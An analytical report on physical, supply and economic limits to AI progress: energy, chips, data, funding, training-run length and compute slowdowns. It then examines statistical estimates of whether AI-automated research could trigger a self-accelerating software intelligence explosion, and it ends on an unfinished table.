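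The limit applies only to chips that throw away the energy in each switch and wire. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that a computer can avoid Landauer's limit if it never erases information, so that its inputs could always be worked out from its outputs. Such "reversible" computers have no known minimum energy use, but they would require very different circuits. The human brain also shows that physics allows more efficient hardware. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that it may be up to 100 times as efficient as the best AI chips.

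The limit caps computation per joule, so even if nobody finds a way past it, people can still compute more by buying more energy. But it would end the steady fall in the price of computing, because the cost of electricity would set a minimum.

### A disputed physical limit

Bostrom's list of future dangers includes weapons from molecular nanotechnology, and scientists have argued about whether physics rules out this technology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. If an assembler and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion assemblers after ten hours.

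Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, and that there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers because the fingers are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often stick to the finger and couldn't be released.

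Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring two molecules together in the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry, much as ribosomes in cells do when they build proteins. In an exchange published by *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that simply pushing two molecules together mechanically would not produce the desired reaction.

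A single example of precise chemistry by mechanical positioning would refute this last objection, and Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues had reported one earlier in 2003. They used only the mechanical force of a microscope's tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put single atoms back. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used a similar method at room temperature to write the letters "Si" in atoms.

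These experiments refute the claim that it can't be done at all, but they are far from factory production. A person guides one tip, which moves one atom at a time on a carefully prepared surface. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built an artificial molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it took hours to form each bond. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

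*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such manufacturing might achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theoretical models. That was a better answer than either side gave. Twenty years later, the argument that the technology is impossible is weaker, but nobody has shown that it would be fast or accurate enough to matter.

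### The 2024 projection for AI

For AI, most of the dispute is about supplies. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the computing power used in the largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models, could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4, would probably be possible by then. It also estimated how large a run each supply would allow.

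| Supply or limit | Largest run possible by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power from many US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the run | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. In *AI in 2030*, it still considered the trend feasible, but also listed a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation as likely causes of a slowdown.

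So far, training runs have kept up with the projection. Epoch AI's baseline was Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, which took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Growing fourfold in a year would bring that to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But that is only one model, and reaching the figure for 2030 would still require a 400-fold increase. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs since.

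### Electricity

Training Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s took about 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run that Epoch considered would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expected more efficient chips to divide the power needed by four, 8-bit arithmetic to divide it by two, and a run three times as long to divide it by three. Power would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts, which is a little over 1 per cent of average US electricity generation in 2023 (477 gigawatts).

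If developers can train the largest models with 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin's figures imply that about 2 gigawatts would be enough for the same run. One of the largest AI data centres, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

AI's demand for power is growing quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put it at more than 10 gigawatts worldwide. By July, a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's demand. If half of that demand is in the United States, AI there already uses at least a third of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch expected to be available for AI in the country in 2030.

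Epoch estimated that companies could get large amounts of new gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to build it. Connecting to the grid can take just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier. Local opposition can add to the wait. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power, as xAI did with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.

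A shortage of power mainly delays buyers rather than deterring them through higher prices, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 chip for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. Most buyers would pay even if the price of electricity doubled.

The clearest sign that power is the constraint would be finished chips sitting in storage because there is nowhere to plug them in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had this problem. If the whole industry had it, we would expect the capacity of working data centres to grow more slowly than chip sales for a year or more. But the record for computing power at a single site was still doubling every seven months in June 2026, according to Epoch AI.

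### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. If Grok 4 trained for 100 days on H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed, it needed about 145,000 of them, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time. With runs growing fourfold a year and the world total growing 2.5-fold, the largest run would use 10 per cent of the total by 2029 and 40 per cent by 2032. Epoch assumed that the most a company could obtain for a single run was somewhere between those two shares. So unless chip production speeds up, growth in training runs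 will have to slow to roughly that of the chip supply around 2030.

Companies can postpone this by outbidding other users. According to one of the studies collected in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even if they took all of it, they would have only three to five times as much as they did then.

There were several signs of a computing shortage in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Alderson reported on his personal blog, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expected little relief before new factories open in 2028.

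High prices don't show that progress has slowed, because prices can also rise when demand grows even faster than a rapidly growing supply. The sales figures suggest this is happening. Broadcom shipped Google AI chips with twice as much total computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Better software and better-suited chips also helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

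A chip shortage would obstruct progress if prices stayed high while growth in the computing power sold fell well below 2.5-fold, say to 1.5-fold, for a year or more. Ending the shortage would then take about as long as building a factory, usually two to four years. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Much of that spending will not increase chip production for years.

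### Training data

Larger training runs need more data. A common rule is that training takes six operations for every token and every parameter (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is about 20 tokens for each parameter. For *D* tokens, the two rules give:

operations = 6 × *D* × (*D* ÷ 20) = 0.3 *D*<sup>2</sup>

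Because *D* is squared, fourfold growth in computing power requires only twice as much data. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the public web contained about 500 trillion words and would grow by 50 per cent by 2030, or about 7 per cent a year. After allowing for images, video, repeated use of the same text and the removal of low-quality material, it expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens to be available, which is between half and 25 times what the run would need.

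Demand that doubles every year soon overtakes a supply that grows by 7 per cent. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

Developers already use synthetic data, which AI systems produce. Suppose a model tries a programming problem 100 times and two of its programs pass the tests. The developers can then train it on those two correct examples, which no person had to write. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on this kind of feedback. It should also work for much of AI research, where AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps.

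The method needs a quick and reliable check. A computer can test a program in seconds, but a biology experiment may take weeks and give an unclear result. The model also has to succeed sometimes, because if all 100 programs fail, there is nothing to learn from. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, raises the concern that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained from ordinary text. If so, running out of text would matter even for programming.

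Better algorithms may also get more out of the same text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers predicting that a shortage of good data will hold AI back, and one arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If algorithms doubled the value of each token every year, that alone would meet the growth in demand.

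We can test whether data is the constraint by comparing tasks. If it is, models trained with more computing power will keep improving at mathematics and programming but hardly improve at work that nobody can check quickly, such as judging a business plan. It is hard to say how long it would take to get the missing data, because that depends on the field. A company could write new programming tests in weeks, while collecting the results of clinical trials would take years.

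### The length of training runs

Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time.

The best length depends on how fast everything else is improving. If a run has to finish by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more time but commits the developers to older chips and methods. Cunningham and colleagues mention one measure on which better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so together they improve about 6.25-fold. A run of *T* years then achieves an amount proportional to:

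*T* ÷ 6.25<sup>*T*</sup>

This is largest when *T* is 1 ÷ ln 6.25 years, or about six and a half months. Runs of three months and of a year each achieve about 80 per cent as much. Epoch also thought runs longer than a year were unlikely, because developers would want to switch to better methods.

If chips and algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about 20 days. Long training runs therefore needn't slow an acceleration as much as it first appears, although each run would have less computing time. Developers can also keep improving a finished model with further training instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

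The length of a training run also limits how much computation it can use. Each training step must pass signals through every layer of the model and between chips, and the next step can't begin until they arrive. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point this adds little. Epoch calls this limit the latency wall and estimated that it would stop runs from growing beyond 15 to 500 times the size of its projected run for 2030. Getting past it would require faster connections or new training methods, which could take years to develop.

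If training time were the main obstruction, the time between major models would stop shrinking even as other research got faster. AI companies could report that interval without revealing their methods.

### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it spent $433 million, so its spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate it would spend $640 billion a year by 2028, about 2 per cent of the US economy, and about $10 trillion by 2030, a third of it. One company can't spend that much unless AI has made the economy far larger by then, so the growth rate has to fall within a few years.

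The companies that build most of the data centres are also nearing the limit of what they can fund from their operations. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To spend more than that, they have to borrow or use up savings. They are rich enough to borrow a great deal, but they will have to convince lenders that AI will earn the money back.

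Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40 per cent of total growth, a larger contribution than computer investment made at the height of the dot-com boom. Chan and colleagues say that AI companies are spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

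Funding can grow faster than the supply of power, chips or data. A company whose revenue is growing can raise billions within months, and if AI makes the economy grow, there will be more to invest. But funding can also shrink faster than those supplies. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares took 15 years to regain its peak. A similar loss of confidence could delay AI for years even if there were plenty of power and chips.

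Prices help to distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of chips or power. If companies cut their orders while the price of renting AI chips falls, money is the constraint. If orders keep growing while that price rises, the constraint is chips or power. The evidence from 2026 looks more like a shortage of chips and power.

### What a slowdown in computing power would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much AI progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly. They measured progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The research organisation METR had found that the 50 per cent time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

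In their model, more computing power helps in two ways. Using ten times as much to train an AI model makes its time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Companies also use computing power for experiments that lead to better algorithms. Using ten times as much for these experiments eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient, which has nearly the same effect as another tenfold increase in training. Together, the two effects make the time horizon almost eight times as long.

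This implies that time horizons and computing power grow in proportion. Suppose computing power has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold, so that it doubles half as often. Time horizons would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that need a month of working time would take about 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, which a news site reported in September 2025. Under those plans, computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80 per cent success rate would be delayed by seven years. The delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

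Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the AI models used much the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. Time horizons rose with computing power roughly as the model predicts, but levelled off slightly at the highest amounts. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

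The most important assumption is that algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power, so a larger or cleverer research workforce makes no difference. This assumption rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues also counted the contribution of human researchers, halving the growth of computing power still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, so including them changed the result little. But they didn't model AI systems taking over the research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects companies to make up for part of a slowdown by investing more in algorithms, and expects AI to speed up the research once it can do tasks that take people tens of hours.

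*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a longer delay, with growth in training runs becoming three to four times slower after 2027–29. Progress that took about six years before the slowdown would then take 20 to 25 years. According to the paper, however, AI might reach some crucial level of ability first.

The main test of both forecasts is still to come, because the predicted slowdown hasn't started. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about threefold a year. If growth in computing power slows in 2028 or 2029 and time horizons keep doubling as fast as before, Whitfill and colleagues' model is wrong, and better software is compensating for the slower growth.

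## Statistical estimates of whether AI research can speed itself up

If computing power grows more slowly, faster software progress than today's could make up for it, and the obvious way to get that is to have AI systems do AI research. Several groups have used past data to estimate whether such systems could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Their estimates range from a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half to one that soon fades. The difference depends on a few quantities that AI companies could measure but mostly haven't published.

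### The feedback loop and what slows it

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 academics and industry researchers, describe a two-step loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, because they work faster and can do more of the job. That workforce produces still better AI systems.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models, and that none of the capacity goes to customers.

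Four frictions work against AI research speeding itself up: diminishing returns, shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs.

Researchers have measured these frictions unevenly. They have several estimates of diminishing returns and one inconclusive estimate of how much a shortage of computing power would matter. Chan and colleagues found almost no direct data on hard-to-automate tasks or slow processes.

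There are reasons to expect AI to help with some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where a computer can easily check the result, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then stall until AI can improve the other parts too.

### Estimates of the returns to research

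If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows when *r* is below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* in three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and compared that count with earlier estimates of how fast software had become more efficient.

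The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For computer vision the estimate is 1.26, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it is 1.89, and the interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one that lies entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is wider still, at 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that many language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and that this idea draws heavily on computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves out that work. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the research they counted, total effort rose less than the count suggests, and the true *r* is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume steady progress, because the figures for software efficiency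 are averages over several years.

The paper therefore uses another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing is given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Those last two rates put *r* at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

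A larger problem is that all these estimates come from years when laboratories were gaining chips as well as people, but in a software-driven intelligence explosion only the number of AI researchers would grow. If researchers and chips combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, and chips have two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill show that every estimate of *r* must then be divided by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval from 3.21 to 1.07.

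Going by this study, an explosion looks more likely than not without the adjustment but unlikely with it. Whether to make the adjustment depends on σ.

### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used the unadjusted estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They averaged the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 for the effect of adding researchers and β = 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality, *A*, Jones's idea equation becomes:

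growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>λ − β</sup> = *A*<sup>0.39</sup>

Each time software quality doubles, progress becomes 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so that is the length of the first doubling. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

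4.5 months × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. To get this result, they have to assume that:

- AI does all of the research, so no human task holds it up, and it starts at today's pace.
- The stock of chips is fixed, but research never runs short of experimental compute or data.
- The effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality.
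- λ and β keep their average values through all nine doublings.
- Every improvement goes straight back into research, with no wait for training runs.
- Software can become about 500 times as efficient before it reaches any limit.

Assuming that progress starts at today's pace is cautious, since millions of new AI researchers might shorten the first doubling. The assumption about the workforce is harder to judge. It holds if models become cheaper to run, but if they become more capable instead, nobody knows how many extra researchers the improvement is worth, and it could be many more than proportionality implies. Chan and colleagues call the assumption potentially questionable.

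A 500-fold gain may be well within the limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, assumed that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient after full automation. But this range is an assumption, and its top is ten billion times its bottom.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd, since λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's equation. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. The speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β, so an error in λ would matter even if *r* is right. With the same *r* but λ reduced to 1, the 17 months become about 23.

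The result is much more sensitive to *r*. With β set to 1, the table gives the result for four values of *r*: the bottom of the interval for computer vision, the threshold, the average Chan and colleagues used, and the central estimate for language models.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | 8 years | one-fifth |
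| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years | the same |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.89 | 54% | 10 months | 260 times |

All four values are within the published uncertainty. At the 260-fold pace, a doubling would take about half a day. No one could train or test a model in that time, which is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. Economists have mostly used the equation for growth of a few per cent a year. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

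### Can researchers replace experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year.

When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other will buy more computing power per researcher. σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when researchers' relative pay rises by 1 per cent. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so researchers and computing power looked like good substitutes. If so, more AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more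 from small ones.

But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so a laboratory may need to test it at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power. They calculated this number by dividing a laboratory's research computing power by the amount it used for training. This time σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but zero is well within the estimate's margin of error. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments at all, or the reverse.

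An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose that over some years wages stay the same, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and a laboratory's research computing power per researcher grows 100-fold. Labour has become ten times as expensive relative to computing power, and the laboratory has responded with that 100-fold increase, which gives σ = 2.

Now suppose the laboratory's largest training run also grew 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Yet the laboratory still runs the same number of experiments per researcher. It hasn't replaced experiments with people even though experiments cost more, so σ = 0.

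The two values of σ lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible under the usual condition that *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of experiments caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion.

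Showing that σ is below 1 would rule out an endless acceleration but not a dramatic one, because the ceiling could still be high. A forum post by Tom Davidson, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Research could then make a year's progress in 12 days, at least until ideas got harder to find. At σ = 0.5, with equal weights, progress could never be more than twice as fast.

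Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of fixed difficulty, such as training a model as good as last year's, but not for a near-frontier experiment. They make the frontier model more capable for the same computing power, and near-frontier experiments have to keep up with it. If a training run uses three times as much computing power as a laboratory has for research, the laboratory has enough for a third of a full-size experiment both before and after the improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster because better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past, but this argument doesn't work for near-frontier experiments.

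Running smaller experiments is a better way around the bottleneck. If a laboratory can predict a full-size result from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. That number is still fixed, however, so progress could keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at making such predictions. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago which found that the improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and test.

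The data can't show which version of the analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every laboratory used one-third as much for research as for training each year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, which would be a ratio of nine to one.

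An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it were the same factor every year, but it would if it changed over time. The near-frontier version is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a constant ratio means that no laboratory ever changed its number of near-frontier experiments. The 98 per cent of variation in the data that this version appears to explain is also less impressive than it sounds, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research computing power from training computing power and then used training computing power to explain it.

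They tried several variations:

| Sample or method | σ for raw computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price for computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for wages and computing use influencing each other | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The near-frontier estimates are all close to or below zero. Most of the estimates for raw computing power are well above 1, but pricing it differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make computing power a complement. The more optimistic result therefore depends on the pricing method as well as on ignoring the size of experiments. Neither result is strong evidence, but the idea that experiments must grow with the models is plausible in itself and gives more reason to expect a bottleneck than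 the 27 observations do.

### Improvements that need large scale

Growth in computing power may also have made past software progress look better than it was. Estimates of *r* count every gain in algorithmic efficiency (the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given level of ability) as the result of research. But some algorithms help only when there is a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones otherwise. If chips had stopped improving, researchers could have had the same idea and gained much less from it.

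Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Tadepalli, they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. That remainder is about 9 per cent a year, while the usual estimates are closer to a threefold gain every year.

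This would bias *r* upward, because the measured gains required more chips as well as more research. Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to illustrate this. In the usual one, an AI system's ability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computing power. If both are 100, ability is 10,000, and a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it to a million. In an extreme alternative, improving algorithms beyond what the available computing power can support adds nothing, so the same gain leaves ability at 10,000 until someone builds more chips.

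They also suggest a reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because laboratories were planning to build at large scale. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed stock of chips, and they couldn't have tested designs that needed far more computing power than existed. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is reasonable, but it means we can't infer from the past how fast such a search would succeed.

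The result of Tadepalli's calibration depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. In his model, a software-driven explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run and to take over more research tasks, both fast enough. To estimate how fast the cost of running AI falls, he pools four estimates of efficiency growth, including the 9 per cent from Gundlach and colleagues, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The return would be about 0.1 using only the 9 per cent figure, and about 1.4 using his preferred estimate, which is based on the falling price of running AI models.

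AI seems to be taking over research tasks faster. Tadepalli estimates this from AI time horizons, assuming that a system can do every research task up to a certain length. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The estimated return is 3.45, though the interval again extends below 1.

Both conditions hold in about half of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published estimates. In his simulations, the outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth with the slowest progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

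### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues found a way to do without σ. They ask how much a better AI model raises research effort in practice, which already reflects any bottlenecks in force at the time. AI progress then has a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it speeds up without more people, chips or other outside inputs, if the product of three quantities is above 1:

(gain in efficiency from more research effort) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better efficiency)

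They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. They set the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency has been growing about threefold a year, as have research staff and experimental compute. To estimate the last quantity, they compared models trained with different amounts of computing power and found that tripling efficiency should add about seven points to the index, which makes the quantity 6.5 in their units. The product therefore reaches 1 when each additional point raises research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

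If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, seven points would raise it nearly threefold, about enough to triple efficiency again and keep the loop going.

The closest available evidence is a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude, the company's AI model, made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort by less than 90 per cent, and each round of the loop would be weaker than the one before.

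Even 9 per cent is a high estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also depends on computing as well as staff time. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

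The gain per point could also be rising rapidly, which an average would not show. Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points had made engineers only 20 per cent more productive in total. Each of the last eight would then have added about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. So the fourfold gain, if taken at face value, shows only that the loop was too weak on average since early 2025, and it may be strong enough now.

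The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and each implies a different threshold if everything else stays the same.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What it measures | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Small training runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | The largest training runs | 18% |
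| 3-fold a year | Their main assumption | 15% |
| 10-fold a year | All improvements, including those after the main training run | 7% |

If the tenfold figure is right, even the average gain of 9 per cent is above the threshold, and AI progress may already be accelerating by itself. But the loop is far from sustaining itself if the right figure is 1.5-fold. We therefore can't use the calibration to determine with any confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on. It does show what to measure, and a critic who expects the acceleration to fade can use it to make a claim that results from successive models could refute.

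Crossing the threshold would not guarantee fast progress in everything. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so other abilities could lag behind.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful missing number may be the share of R&D budgets spent on running AI researchers, rather than on human staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. If companies spend efficiently, the effect of one more point on research effort equals that share multiplied by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth as much as the point. Older estimates put that increase at about 15 to 30 per cent, so the effect would reach the 15 per cent threshold only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of the budget.

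They think the share is still low. If it were 10 per cent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. If a company reported spending most of its R&D budget on AI researchers, that would be strong evidence that the loop is close to sustaining itself, especially if the company's algorithms were also improving faster. If the share stayed at 10 per cent for years, that would support the critics, since companies would be choosing to spend their money on something else.

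Laboratories could measure σ directly by randomly varying research teams' labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive with people and cheaper with AI agents. Agents also allow a much more informative test. The table uses the textbook formula with equal weights to show how much research effort would rise if a team got more researchers but no more computing power.

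| σ | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
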